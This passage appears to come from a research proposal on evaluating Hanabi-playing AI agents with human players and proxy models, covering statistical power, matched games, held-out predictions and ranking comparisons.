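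The standard errors in the first trial by Hu and colleagues imply that one person's score with an agent has a standard deviation of about 10 points. With 200 games each, and ignoring the benefit of having some people play with both agents:

Standard error of the difference between two agents = 10 × √(2 ÷ 200) = 1 point

An observed gap of 2 points would therefore equal two standard errors. A true gap of 2.8 points would produce an observed gap at least that large about four times in five. Half the people should be regular H-Group players, and the study should report results separately for players and non-players. Within each group, the standard error of the difference rises to 1.4 points.

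Each agent plays with the proxies on the same 200 shuffles and seats as in the human games, plus 10,000 other games. The matched games would show how strongly human and proxy scores correlate, and therefore whether using proxies can reduce the number of human games needed.

The researchers estimate the correction from eight of the agents. They then publish predictions for the other four, including two best responses, before looking at the human results for those four. Checking the predictions against these results tests whether the correction carries over to new agents.

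Randomly splitting the 400 people into two halves and comparing their rankings would show roughly how high a tau is realistic. Zhou and colleagues collected three separate batches of human conversations for a similar reason. On their 100-point measure of resemblance to people, one batch scored 92.7 when compared with another, and the best simulator scored 76.0.

The researchers should also rank the agents by their self-play scores and by their scores with other kinds of AI agent. If either ranking matches the ranking from play with people as closely as the proxies' ranking does, the proxies add little.

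Zhou and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach: using simulators to compare agents broadly and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers both easy and hard cases. In Hanabi, as in the HAN league, people should also play with some agents that ranked low in the artificial tests.
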